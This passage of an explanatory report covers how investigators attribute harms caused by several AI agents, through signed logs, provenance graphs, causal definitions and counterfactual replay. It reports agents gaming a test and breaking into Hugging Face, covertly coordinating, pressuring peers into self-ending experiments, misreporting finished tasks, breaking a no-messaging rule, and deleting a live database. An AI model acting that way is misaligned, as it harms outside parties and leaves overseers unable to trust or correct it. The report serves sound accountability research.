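Even an accurate log may not show how several components produced a harm together. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, argue that existing records don't show this because developers designed them around failures of single components. They want records to cover what each party knew, or should reasonably have known, as well as what its systems did. In the hospital case, the crucial evidence about fault is the customer's complaint in the spring. It is probably in a support inbox, and an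 investigator who collects only the agents' logs from that week will miss it.

### Signatures, hash chains and provenance graphs

A digital signature helps establish who wrote a record. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. The signer's software combines the private key with the record to produce the signature. Anyone can use the public key to check that the private key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the record since. Showing which company or agent the key belongs to takes separate evidence, such as a register of keys.

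Hash chains protect the order of records. A hash function turns a record of any length into a short fingerprint, and in a chain each fingerprint also depends on the one before. In a toy version, each record is a number, and its fingerprint is the last two digits of the sum of that number and 7 times the previous fingerprint. Starting from zero, the records 12, 45 and 30 have the fingerprints 12, 29 and 33. If someone changes the 45 to 46, the last two fingerprints become 30 and 40 and no longer match the stored ones. Real fingerprints are so long that, in practice, nobody can find another record with the same one.

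The company that holds the chain could still change a record and recalculate every later fingerprint. To guard against this, it can regularly give the latest fingerprint to someone else, such as the company at the other end of a handoff. *A2A-ForensicTrace* (2026) uses a similar safeguard for messages between agents. A signed receipt covers a set of records and the links between them, so an investigator can detect if someone has inserted, deleted, changed or reordered anything. The prototype doesn't include storage for the records or rules on who may read them and for how long, and companies would have to agree on those.

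A hash-chained log takes little time and storage. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites measurements of about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per event. A run with a thousand handoffs would add half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day would add half a terabyte. The log stays this small because each entry holds a fingerprint of the content and a pointer to it, so the company must also store the content itself.

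None of this makes the content of a record true. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) compared free-text, structured and signed handoffs between language-model agents. Under attack, agents using the small open model Qwen3-8B took unsafe actions 60.4 percentage points less often with signed handoffs than with structured ones. The gain came from detecting a problem and stopping, not from making better decisions. But when the attacker corrupted the requirements before signing, unsafe actions increased with all three models tested, and every additional one followed from a properly signed record with bad content. The hospital case had no attacker, and "Thursday 18:00" would have passed every signature check.

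A provenance graph shows how records relate by drawing each item, such as a message, a file or a booking, as a dot with an arrow connecting it to whatever it came from. An investigator can follow the arrows from the carrier's booking back to the "deadline" field without reading thousands of unrelated lines. An arrow shows that an agent used something, but not that it made a difference. For example, the order also contained the hospital's address, which had nothing to do with the delay.

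All three tools also miss anything that happens outside the channel they cover. If the supplier's manager phoned the carrier to say there was no hurry, the agents' records would be authentic and complete but still misleading. A shared document or a message on another service could have the same effect. Training could too, because two agents built on one model may make the same mistake without communicating.

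### Why an agent's own account is weak evidence

An investigator with good records of the handoffs still has to find out what happened inside each agent. The investigator can start with the agent's own report, but it may be wrong. *Agents of Chaos* describes some agents that reported finishing a task when the state of the computer contradicted them. If the sales agent reported "delivery arranged for Thursday 18:00", that would be evidence of what it wrote, but the warehouse gate's scanner and the hospital's delivery slip would be better evidence of the truck's movements. The investigator should trust the agent's report only as far as outside evidence supports it.

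The agent's written reasoning has gaps too, and they may be growing. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A trace that doesn't mention the deadline's meaning is therefore weak evidence that the meaning didn't affect what the agent did. A trace can still be valuable when it contains something the agent's owner would not want recorded.

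Running the agent again may not show what it did the first time, because the same input can produce different outputs. Language models usually choose each piece of text partly at random, and the data around them also changes. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha et al., 2026) cites an analysis that treats this as a fundamental limit on reconstructing what an agent did. Suppose the supplier replays Monday's order 20 times, and the sales agent misreads the deadline in 14 of them. The replays show that the agent is prone to the mistake, but only the original record can show what it did on Monday. Even if the agent never misread the deadline in the replays, Monday's booking would still contain the error.

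### Tracing roles in the Hugging Face attack

The hospital case has three agents, but in July 2026 investigators had to work out what about 1,200 agents had done. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, with some safeguards switched off. Many of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to leave each other messages and looked for ways to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mostly to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face had no part in the test, but agents reached its production systems and some of its private data.

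Identifying the party behind the agents took days. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to investigate its own test, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face login credentials among preserved files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials after the break-in, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Neither company could have made the match from its own records alone. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then.

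OpenAI then invited in two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They published their findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They had a copy of the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts recording agents' actions and written reasoning. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents had joined the attack.

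The board showed what agents had posted, but a message affects another agent only if that agent reads it. Wijk and colleagues therefore matched messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them, in effect building a provenance graph after the event. This corrected their early assumption that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the board, was the name of a project phase. They discovered on their third visit that it belonged to agents.

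The agent that started the board had called itself PHASEONE10841. It later passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger computing budget, which appears in the report as PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted the rest of the name. The newer agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. The recipients often passed parts of the work on. When Wijk and colleagues traced the assignments of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had at some point received work that began with this coordinator. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

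PHASEONE[big] did not lead the attack on Hugging Face. Other agents found the way in and divided up the work. PHASEONE[big] sent some assignments once the attack was under way and apparently stopped pursuing it when the results did not help with the test. The original PHASEONE10841 had a small but early part, because it had asked on the board whether anyone had credentials for Hugging Face. A count of messages would not have shown this, and would have made the busiest agent look like the leader of everything.

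Some agents took part in experiments that ended their own runs. The group wanted to know how the test worked, and some ways of finding out were likely to make an agent crash or fail its task. Coordinators appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left or little chance of passing. When one recruit hesitated, another agent wrote that the results could save "hundreds" and asked it to "please honor commit". The recruit's reasoning suggests that it gave in, although Wijk and colleagues did not confirm that it went through with the experiment. Another agent agreed to a risky experiment and said it would report back, but it never did, and its transcript stops just after the experiment.

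The messages show that another agent had urged on the one that broke itself. Without them, the last transcript would look like an agent breaking itself through carelessness. The messages also show restraint that a list of participants would hide. One agent asked the board for permission to email a real researcher about access to some data, another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first complied.

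The agents could not be sure who had written a message, because anyone could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Several agents then began to sign their messages, and by the end of the day 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. The signatures could show that two messages had been signed with the same key, but nobody had confirmed who owned each key. At least one agent appears to have acted on a signed order without checking the signature.

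These roles describe what the agents did but don't establish who was at fault, and OpenAI ran every agent on the board. An OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from strangers. Wijk and colleagues could not pursue this because it was outside the agreed scope.

### How complete and reliable the evidence was

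On their first visit, Wijk and colleagues received about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. To find out how much was missing, the investigators later drew 100 random messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators found the writers of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

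OpenAI then supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the board. This time the investigators matched 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that had produced them. They linked six more to a likely agent, and one had no known source. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the board's activity that week. This kind of check takes little work, and an investigator could use it on any set of logs that a company has selected.

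The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. Agents had sometimes looked up the time while working, so the investigators used those moments as fixed points and spaced the actions between them evenly. For example, if an agent saw 14:00 at its 10th step and 14:10 at its 30th, its 20th step would get the time 14:05. When the investigators hid known times and estimated them this way, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The method is good enough to order most events on the board, but not to reliably decide which of two agents acted first when they acted seconds apart.

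Some of the records were unreliable because parts were missing and agents had altered others. OpenAI said it had not redacted the transcripts. The investigators saw no sign that it had, but they had to rely partly on the company's word.

The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits, and seven agreed questions. These covered the models, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and the role of the test. The scope excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate and how the behaviour had arisen in training. Someone who wants to assign fault would need to know both. The investigators could not run the research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident.

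Many transcripts ran to millions of word fragments, too much for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI. It produced over a thousand pages of analysis, but it made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but doubted that they would have caught any.

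The main account is still fairly reliable, because it rests on thousands of messages that match the transcripts, and people checked many of the important ones. The figure of 700 participants and most of the claims about the agents' motives are less certain, because they come from GPT-5.6 Sol's classification of the transcripts.

### Access to companies' records

Before this investigation, METR had set out what outsiders would need to examine such an incident properly. According to The Decoder, it wants them to be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, and interview staff. They should also have complete transcripts or access to the environments in which the agents worked. They would need to search a model's training data to learn whether it had behaved this way during training. METR also suggests removing parts of that data and observing how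 the model's behaviour changes. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

Wijk and colleagues got the transcripts and interviews but couldn't run the main model or study its training. They praise OpenAI for sharing as much as it did while its own inquiry was ongoing. They also admit to a conflict of interest, because METR depends on good relations with AI companies and the three investigators did not want to discourage others from inviting outsiders in. These concerns influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

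Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some records private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. OpenAI cited intellectual property as its reason for redacting parts of the Hugging Face report. It also allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, while the investigators' private version had more than 100. A company that expects to be sued also has a reason to disclose little, but is unlikely to give that reason publicly.

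The terms of access affect how much an outsider's findings are worth. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data. It could protect its secrets by redacting what was not public, but METR could tell readers that it had done so and whether any finding depended on the missing material.

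Both reviews concerned a company's assessment of risk, and the company had agreed to them. After an accident, the injured party may get to see much less. *HANSARD* notes that owners of proprietary systems routinely withhold evidence from the people it is used against. The buyer in the hospital case could show the supplier its own log and ask for the sales agent's log in return. Unless a contract or the law required an answer, the supplier could refuse, perhaps just because it didn't want a customer to see how its agent sets prices.

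## Testing which systems caused the harm

A good record shows what every system did, but most of those actions made no difference to the harm. To find the actions that mattered, an investigator has to work out what would have happened without them. This can be hard even when nobody disputes the facts, as in the following hypothetical warehouse accident.

### One collision in four versions

Robot 7 is waiting at the entrance to aisle 4, where a jammed wheel has stopped robot 3. Two agents from different companies can give orders to robot 7. The picking agent sends robots to fetch goods, and the charging agent sends them to recharge.

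In the single-command version, the picking agent orders robot 7 into the aisle to fetch a crate. Robot 7 drives into robot 3 and damages both. Under the but-for test, which is standard in law, an act caused a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. Without the order, robot 7 would have stayed put, so the order caused the collision. The jammed wheel and the warehouse's decision to buy robots also pass this test. Investigators normally treat such facts as background and test only the acts in dispute.

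In the double-command version, the charging agent also orders robot 7 into aisle 4, because the nearest charger is at the far end. Both orders reach the robot's controller at the same moment, and the controller drives the robot in if at least one such order is waiting. Under the but-for test, neither agent now counts as a cause, because the other agent's order alone would have moved the robot. Each company can truthfully say that its agent made no difference, yet the robot would have stayed still if neither agent had sent an order. A case like this, in which a harm has two causes and each is sufficient alone, is called overdetermination.

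In the late-command version, the controller locks when it accepts an order and rejects all others until the robot stops. The picking agent's order arrives first, and the controller rejects the charging agent's order, which arrives half a second later when the robot is already moving. Under the but-for test, neither agent caused the collision, as before, because if either order had been missing, the robot would have followed the other and still collided. But most people would say that the order the robot followed caused the collision and the rejected one did not. This is called preemption, where one potential cause takes effect first and the other never contributes to the outcome.

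In the missing-halt version, the charging agent sends nothing, but a supervising agent monitors the aisles. The warehouse's rules require it to send a halt whenever a robot is about to enter a blocked aisle. The picking agent gives its order, and the supervising agent detects the danger but doesn't send a halt, although one would have stopped robot 7 in time. Both the order and the omission pass the but-for test. Deciding whose omission to test is difficult, because the warehouse's inventory agent could also have sent a halt and didn't.

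### The accident as a set of equations

In the double-command and late-command versions, the agents send the same two orders, and only the controller's handling of them differs. A structural causal model can represent that difference using variables for what happened and equations for how each variable depends on the others. The computer scientist Judea Pearl started this tradition of modelling.

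In the warehouse, P is 1 if the picking agent gives its order and 0 if it doesn't. Likewise, C is 1 if the charging agent gives its order, H is 1 if the supervising agent orders a halt, and D is 1 if the robots collide. The late-command version adds RP, which is 1 if the robot acts on the picking agent's order, and RC, which is 1 if it acts on the charging agent's. In the equations, ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

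| Version | Equations | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Single command | D = P | P = 1 |
| Double command | D = P ∨ C | P = 1, C = 1 |
| Late command | RP = P; RC = C ∧ ¬RP; D = RP ∨ RC | P = 1, C = 1, so RP = 1 and RC = 0 |
| Missing halt | D = P ∧ ¬H | P = 1, H = 0 |

In each equation, the right side sets the left, but not the reverse. To find out what would have happened if one variable had been different, the investigator replaces that variable's equation with a chosen value and recalculates everything that depends on it. In the late-command version, setting P to 0 makes RP 0, which makes RC 1 and D 1. The robots still collide, so the picking agent's order fails the but-for test.

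### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Pearl and another computer scientist, Joseph Halpern, used such models to define an actual cause, meaning a cause of one particular event. The definition has three versions. The latest, which Halpern set out in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), adds one step to the but-for test: the investigator may hold some facts as they were while changing the act. In a model M with background facts u, a set of acts X = x is an actual cause of a harm φ if it meets three conditions:

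- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ. The acts and the harm both happened.
- AC2: there are variables W, with actual values w, and other values x′ for the acts, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. If the investigator changes the acts and freezes W at its actual values, the harm disappears.
- AC3: X is minimal. No smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2.

In the single-command version, setting P to 0 gives D = 0 without freezing any other variables, so the order is a cause. Any single act that passes the but-for test also passes this one, because W, the set of frozen variables, can be empty.

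In the double-command version, setting P to 0 leaves D at 1, whether or not we hold C at its actual value of 1. The same is true with P and C swapped, so neither order alone is a cause. Setting both to 0 gives D = 0, so the pair of orders is the cause, and each order is what Halpern calls part of a cause.

In the late-command version, the investigator sets P to 0 and freezes RC at 0, because the robot never acted on the charging agent's order. RP and D then become 0, so the picking agent's order is a cause. The charging agent's order is not a cause, because setting C to 0 leaves RP at 1, and no freezing can change that, since 1 was its actual value. The pair of orders fails AC3 because the picking agent's order is enough on its own. The world with P and RC both at 0 is odd, since an unlocked controller ignores a valid order in it, but it isolates the route by which the harm came about.

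In the missing-halt version, setting H to 1 or P to 0 gives D = 0. Both the omission and the order are causes.

The restriction to actual values matters because the earlier versions produced false causes by letting the investigator give the other variables values they never had. In one counterexample, A loads a gun for B, who never fires, while C kills a prisoner with a different gun. Under the first version, A's loading of the unused gun was a cause of the death.

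### The NESS test from tort law

Lawyers noticed the weakness of the but-for test long before computer scientists did. The legal scholar Richard Wright, building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, proposed the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test as an alternative. Under this test, an act is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually existed and were together sufficient for the harm, and the set would not have been sufficient without it.

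In the double-command version, the picking agent's order was sufficient for the harm by itself, given the background. It was the only element in the sufficient set, so it was necessary to that set. The same is true of the charging agent's order, so each order is a full cause. In the missing-halt version, the sufficient set contains the order and the absence of a halt, and both are necessary to it.

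The late-command version is harder. The robots collide whenever the charging agent gives its order, so the order looks sufficient for a collision. Halpern raised this objection to the NESS test in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), using an example that Wright had also discussed. Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison works. Wright answers that the poison could be a cause only if Pamela was still alive when it took effect. Halpern replies that the set of conditions is just as sufficient without that one, since Pamela dies either way, and that the test needs a definition of "sufficient".

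*The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) uses structural equations to test whether an act caused a harm. The act must lead to the harm through a chain of steps, and each step must have actually happened and pass the NESS test. The picking agent's order caused the robot to act on it, and that action caused the collision. The charging agent's order never caused the robot to act, so its chain fails at the first step.

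| Version | But-for test | Halpern–Pearl definition (2015) | NESS test, applied step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single command | Picking agent's order | Picking agent's order | Picking agent's order |
| Double command | Neither order | Both orders as one joint cause | Each order |
| Late command | Neither order | Picking agent's order | Picking agent's order |
| Missing halt | The order and the omission | The order and the omission | The order and the omission |

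The chains also create a problem. Suppose the picking agent had sent nothing and the robot had followed the charging agent's order. The picking agent's silence left the controller free to accept that order, which led to the collision. The plain NESS test therefore counts the silence as a cause, even though an order from the picking agent would have led to the same crash. Beckers avoids this by adding a but-for element, which requires the act to make a difference to how the harm came about. The Halpern–Pearl definition also does not count the silence as a cause.

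The definition can also give a different answer from the law when contributions are unequal. In one of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If 120 kilograms would kill the fish, both companies are causes. If 50 would, they are a joint cause. If 80 would, only A is a cause, because only A dumped enough to kill the fish on its own. Halpern notes that the law would typically count B as a contributing cause too. Agents that use unequal amounts of a shared allowance could produce the same pattern. Measuring how much each system contributed requires a separate calculation.

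### Running an incident again with one act changed

The robot's controller follows a fixed rule, so an engineer can write its equation, but nobody can do that for a language model. An investigator who has a copy of the system can instead change one act, rerun everything after it, and see whether the harm still occurs. This is called counterfactual replay. In *CausalFlow* (2026), for example, a program replaces one step of an agent's failed run, reruns all the later steps, and looks for replacements that turn failure into success. The step that matters may come well before the failure becomes visible, as *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) points out in a review of such methods.

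Because language models behave partly at random, one successful replay proves little. To account for this, *ReplayRCA* (2026) describes a method that restores the system to the moment before the act, changes the act, and lets the agent continue five times. The method then does the same with the act unchanged, as a placebo. The score is the success rate with the change minus the success rate without it.

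Suppose a mapping agent told the picking agent "aisle 4 clear", and the picking agent then sent robot 7 into the aisle. When the investigator changes the message to "aisle 4 blocked", the robots avoid the collision in five of five runs, compared with one of five with the original message. The score is 100% minus 20%, or 80 percentage points. If the message made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in that direction about 2% of the time. If the robots had instead avoided the collision in four runs with the changed message and two with the original, that probability would be 26%, and the investigator would need more runs.

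A replay that changes only one act misses the same causes as the but-for test. In the double-command version, removing either order changes nothing. In the late-command version, if the picking agent's order is removed, the other order takes effect. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a proposed system for auditing groups of agents, therefore combines replay with the Halpern–Pearl definition. It changes every act in the suspected cause, holds the frozen facts at their actual values, and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by a set amount.

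Du and Chen also say that an exact replay requires the same model weights, software and random choices. Even the number of requests a server handles at once can change the result, because it can change the order in which the computer adds numbers and therefore how it rounds them. Exact replays therefore have to run one at a time on an otherwise idle server. An investigator can rarely control any of these conditions when another company hosts the model, and has to rely on statistics from repeated runs instead.

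### The ROGUE-AI replications

In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (November 2026), Wang, Alam and colleagues at Texas A&M University test the causes that public reports gave for incidents with AI agents. Their system, ROGUE-AI, rebuilds an incident offline in two copies that should differ only in the reported cause. Agents do the same task in both copies, and ordinary code, rather than the agents' own reports, determines whether the harm occurred.

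In one incident, in July 2025, a coding agent from the firm Replit deleted a company's live database. According to the report, this happened because the agent's development work used the same database as the live site. In the rebuilt incident, the software's tests wipe that shared database, while in the control copy they use a temporary one. Agents wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

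Wang and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 incidents and ran five models from four companies on them. Depending on the model, agents caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions that included the condition blamed for the incident, and in at most 1% of sessions without it. But in 51 of the 108 replications, none of the five models caused the harm in the main runs.

They also rebuilt the first step of the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents began leaving each other messages. In their version, 70 agents worked separately, and half could not finish because their decryption key had supposedly gone to another agent. When one line of the configuration listed a shared message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests for it. When the line listed a read-only site instead, none of the 70 agents posted, although the board was still running. In a separate run with a rule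 forbidding messages, 39 of 50 agents without a key posted anyway. The evidence is weaker than the number of agents suggests, because the statistical test counted every agent as a separate trial even though all 35 agents without a key read other agents' posts, so one request may have prompted the next.

To find out why agents caused harm, Wang and colleagues went back to the harmful step in 208 sessions and had the same model choose again, with one element of the context changed each time. They counted an element as a cause if changing it at least halved the harm and adding a neutral note of the same length did not. They found at least one cause in 118 sessions. Most often, the task had asked for the harmful step or the agent had never seen the danger. Some of the other 90 sessions may have had two causes that were each enough to produce the harm, which changing one element at a time would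 miss.

Another experiment tested warnings on replications where agents caused harm in at least 85% of sessions. A note that named the danger and its consequence cut the rate to 1 session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and to 62% or less for the other four models. With a neutral note, the rate stayed at 83% or more, so the content of the warning mattered, not just the interruption.

The replications also show that changing the model can mislead an investigator. Older or weaker models repeated 23 of the 51 incidents that the five models did not, with nothing else changed. One was a mistaken transfer of $441,000 from a digital wallet. If the company behind such an agent had since switched to a newer model, an investigator who replayed the incident could wrongly conclude that the reported conditions were harmless.

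Missing context has a similar effect. Wang and colleagues reproduced another 16 incidents after changes such as giving agents more turns or restoring a detail of the product. They never reproduced the remaining 12. In seven of those, the reports described the harmful command but little of the conversation that led to it, so the builders had to guess the rest. Such guesses can change whether the harm recurs. When a second model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the first versions, the two sets gave the same result, harm or no harm, for only 6.

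These experiments test whether a condition can make agents cause a kind of harm. They do not establish what caused the original incident, which may have involved a different model and other conditions. *Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) illustrates the difference with smoking. Smoking causes cancer in general, but a patient wants to know whether it caused their own cancer.

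### Disputes about the model

Critics of formal definitions object that the answer depends on which variables the model includes. If an investigator leaves RP and RC out of the late-command version, its equation becomes D = P ∨ C, the same as in the double-command version, and the rejected order becomes part of a cause.

Halpern accepts that a verdict depends on the model used, and he considers this an advantage because it lets people argue about which model describes the events better. Courts already do this when, for example, a lawyer uses evidence of which side the bullet entered to show that one person's shot killed the victim and another's did not. In the warehouse, the controller's log of the rejected order serves the same purpose.

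This is a good reply when the models differ about a fact, but sometimes they differ only in how they describe it. In the double-command version, the charging agent's company could add a variable OC for "only the charging agent gave an order" and write OC = C ∧ ¬P and D = P ∨ OC. Both agents gave orders, so OC was 0. If the investigator holds OC at 0 and sets P to 0, the model no longer produces a collision. The picking agent's order is now a full cause, and the charging agent's order isn't part of one. The picking agent's company could write the same model with the roles reversed, and neither model would contain a false statement. Halpern defends such results by saying that the variables reflect what the modeller cares about, but that doesn't help a court when two companies care about different things. An investigator should give one order priority over another only if something in the controller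 gave it that priority.

Omissions raise a related problem. If the model has a variable for every agent that could have sent a halt, the inventory agent's silence is a cause too, and so is the silence of every other agent on the network. Equations alone can't settle which omissions should count as causes. A bodyguard who puts an antidote into a drink that nobody has poisoned fits the same equation as the double-command version, yet few people would say the antidote helped save the drinker. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) therefore adds a ranking of how normal different situations are. The investigator considers only alternatives at least as normal as what happened. Sending a halt is normal for the supervising agent but not for the inventory agent, so only the supervising agent's silence remains a cause.

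The ranking gives the modeller more freedom, which could make the problem worse. Halpern admits that the right choice of ranking can make any claim about causes false. He replies that people don't choose norms freely when they judge causes. They rely on how often things happen, on moral rules and on conventions, and the law adds statutes, contracts and the standard of a reasonable person. Du and Chen apply a strict form of this idea, giving an omission a variable only if an agent had a duty to act. The warehouse's written rule would meet that standard. The duty determines which omissions the investigator tests, but it does not prove that the supervising agent's owner was careless. The agent may have sent no halt because its network had failed without warning.

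### Systems too large to check completely

Another objection is that the calculation becomes impossible in large systems. To test one act, an investigator may have to try freezing every possible set of facts. With 20 other yes-or-no variables, there are about a million sets, and each additional variable doubles that number. Halpern proved that deciding whether even a single act is a cause is NP-complete, so a proposed answer is easy to check, but finding one can become impractical as the model grows.

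Investigators can often find a cause without testing every combination of factors. Ibrahim and Pretschner (2020), in *From Checking to Inference*, mention a 95-factor model of a 2002 mid-air collision over Germany. Those factors have about 4 × 10²⁸ possible subsets. They turned the search into a standard optimisation problem that fast software can solve. On models with more than 8,000 variables, their program checked a suspected cause in seconds and found causes in minutes when it wasn't given a suspect. But the program requires yes-or-no variables and a complete set of equations, which investigators don't have for language models.

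The algorithms of Reyd and colleagues can handle random behaviour and variables with more than two values. They need only a way to check whether the harm occurs after a given change, such as a simulator. However, they may miss causes, and for each kind of problem someone has to write a rule that estimates how close the harm is to disappearing. With language-model agents, every check also requires new runs. Testing 1,000 combinations with ten two-minute runs each would take about two weeks if the runs were done one at a time.

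Feedback also makes models larger, because the standard definition doesn't allow two variables to depend on each other, as the two booksellers' prices did. An investigator can remove the loop by giving each price a separate variable for each day. One shop's price on Monday then affects the other's later that day, which affects the first shop's price on Tuesday. Modeling 52 rounds of the price spiral this way would require 104 variables.

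Du and Chen reduce the work by requiring every message to list the earlier messages that it responds to. Their program traces these references back from the harm and searches exhaustively among the messages it reaches. It can skip most of the messages in a busy warehouse, but it will miss any influence that no agent recorded.

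## Measuring how much each system contributed

Suppose eleven agents from different companies vote on whether to release a payment. Six approvals are enough, and they release it to a fraudster. Causal tests can show which votes were causes, but not whether a vote mattered as much at 11–0 as at 6–5. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure how much each vote contributed, but these methods measure different things and can give very different results for the same accident.

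### How close an act came to being decisive

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern define an act's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have had to change for the act to become decisive. An act that was not a cause has degree 0.

If the vote was 6–5, any approving agent could have stopped the payment by switching its vote alone, so k is 0 and each approver has degree 1. At 11–0, five other approvers would first have to switch to bring the vote to 6–5, so k is 5 and each approver has degree 1/6. At 8–3, k is 2 and the degree is 1/3. Agents that voted against the payment have degree 0 in every case.

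These degrees do not add up to a fixed total. They sum to 6 for the six approvers in a 6–5 vote and to about 1.8 for the eleven approvers in an 11–0 vote.

In the warehouse accident with two simultaneous orders, each order has degree 1/2, because removing one makes the other decisive. If the controller instead locks after the first order, that order, which the robot followed, has degree 1 if the investigator accepts a scenario in which the controller is unlocked but still ignores the other order. Otherwise the investigator has to remove the other order to make the first one decisive, and that change lowers the degree to 1/2. The rejected order has degree 0 either way.

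Engineers can use the degree to find weak points, since a component with degree 1 has no backup. If any one of three components can keep a service running, each has degree 1/3 for the service's success, and the service survives the loss of any two.

Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. The only voter in a 1–0 vote has degree 1, and so does each of the hundred voters on the winning side of a 100–99 vote. The degree also ignores the size of a contribution. In the earlier river example, where company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant and company B dumps 60, each has degree 1/2 if 50 kilograms would kill the fish. To correct this, they suggest dividing an act's weight by the combined weight of the act and the other changes needed. That gives A 100/160, or 0.625, and B 0.375. But if it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, each company's dumping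 is decisive, so no other change is needed and both still get 1.

In a later version of the degree, adapted to the newer Halpern–Pearl definition, an agent can get a lower degree because it would have tried again. This version also counts each fact that the investigator has to freeze. Suppose a payment agent sends money to the wrong account at 9:00, and its software would have sent it at 10:00 if the first attempt had not gone through. To make the 9:00 transfer decisive, the investigator has to freeze the fact that no second transfer happened, so the degree is 1/2. An agent that would have tried only once has degree 1. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, make this point with the example of a poisoner and propose not counting an agent's own later acts, which gives 1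 in both cases.

They also object that the degree uses only the cause that gives each agent the highest number and ignores how many others the agent took part in. For a five-round card game that two cooperating agents failed to win, they listed 19 minimal sets of different moves that would have won it. One agent had most of the responsibility when they counted each cause once, but the other's share grew as they included more of the alternatives.

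### Blame and what an agent could have known

To calculate the degree of responsibility, an investigator must know all the relevant facts, some of which the agent may not have known when it acted. Chockler and Halpern define blame as the degree of responsibility averaged over the situations the agent considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely it thought each one was. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, but only one rifle has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

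Suppose an agent approves the payment without seeing the other votes, and considers results of 11–0, 8–3 and 6–5 equally likely. Its blame is (1/6 + 1/3 + 1)/3, or 1/2, whatever the actual count.

The result depends on whose beliefs the investigator uses. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it can kill people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The doctor's blame is 0 when judged by their own beliefs, but high when judged by the beliefs of a doctor who had read the literature and taken the patient's blood pressure. For an AI agent, the investigator could start from the messages and documents the agent had access to, but the deployer decides much of what an agent can see.

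### The Shapley value at an icy junction

The Shapley value divides a total among participants by averaging what each adds to every possible group of the others. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a way to divide the gains from cooperation, and it works for losses too. If v(S) is the value of a group S and there are n participants, the share of participant i is:

Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

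The sum covers every group S that does not include i. The weights make it equal to the average amount i adds when the participants join one at a time, taken over every possible order. For the eleven voting agents, each approver's share is 1/6 in a 6–5 vote and 1/11 in an 11–0 vote, so the shares add up to 1 in both cases.

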